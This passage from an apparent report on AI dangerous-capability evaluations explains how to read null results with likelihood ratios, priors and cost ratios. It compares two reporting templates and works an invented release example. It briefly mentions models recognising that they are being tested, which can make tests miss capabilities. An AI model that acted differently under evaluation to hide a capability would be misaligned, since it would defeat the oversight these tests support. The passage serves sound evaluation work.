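The decision rule gives a rough idea of how high that probability should be. If a false assumption would make the test miss every capable model, the miss rate is at least the probability that the assumption is false. With even prior odds and an L of 100, the assumption has to be at least 99% likely, however good the test is otherwise. With a prior of 5%, 81% would be enough. For models that are unlikely to be capable, always requiring a very high probability is therefore stricter than the decision rule. Barnett and Thiergart might reply that nobody can estimate the prior well enough to justify relaxing that requirement. They note that forecasters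 of AI capabilities have no established track record.

### What a report must state

To calculate the likelihood ratio, a reader needs the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and enough detail to judge whether those figures apply to the model in question. Applying the decision rule also requires a prior and a cost ratio. Two documents propose what evaluators should record. Kaur offers a template for null results. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests. The network's members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan.

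| What the reader needs | Kaur | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of what the test measures | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Yes, with what counts as one | Yes |
| Prompts and settings tried, including discarded ones | Type of procedure only | Yes |
| Whether safeguards were on | No | Yes |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | No | Yes |
| Correlation between attempts | Yes | No |
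| Sensitivity on a positive control | Yes | No |
| False-positive rate | Yes, or an upper limit | No |
| Prior odds and cost ratio | Yes | No |

The two lists complement each other, because a sensitivity figure means little without the settings that produced it, and the settings alone don't show how often the test misses a capable model. The network's guide excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming and tests of AI agents from its scope, so it wasn't meant to supply a likelihood ratio. It does call for complete logs, from which evaluators could see how close the failed attempts came to success. It also calls for tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, since otherwise the reported score may be too high.

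Current practice falls well short of either list. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measured harm rate reported with both the exact number of harmful results and the exact total. No document gave the correlation between results.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart would exempt such information from publication. Anthropic said it redacted confidential details from METR's November assessment because they could help rival developers move faster. Neither reason seems to apply to the main inputs. A developer can state how many positive controls its test detected without revealing its prompts, tools or training methods.

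An invented example shows how readers could use this information. A developer reports that its test detected 11 of 12 positive controls and flagged none of ten negative controls, and that it used a prior of 20% and an L of 100. If these detection rates are exact, the null result has a likelihood ratio of 1/12, or 0.083. With that prior and L, the limit for release without safeguards is 0.04, so the developer should not release the model on this evidence. A reader with a prior of 5% would have a limit of 0.19 and could support release. But detecting 11 of 12 controls is also compatible with a sensitivity as low as 66%, which would raise the ratio to 0.34, so a cautious reader with the same 5% prior would want more controls first.
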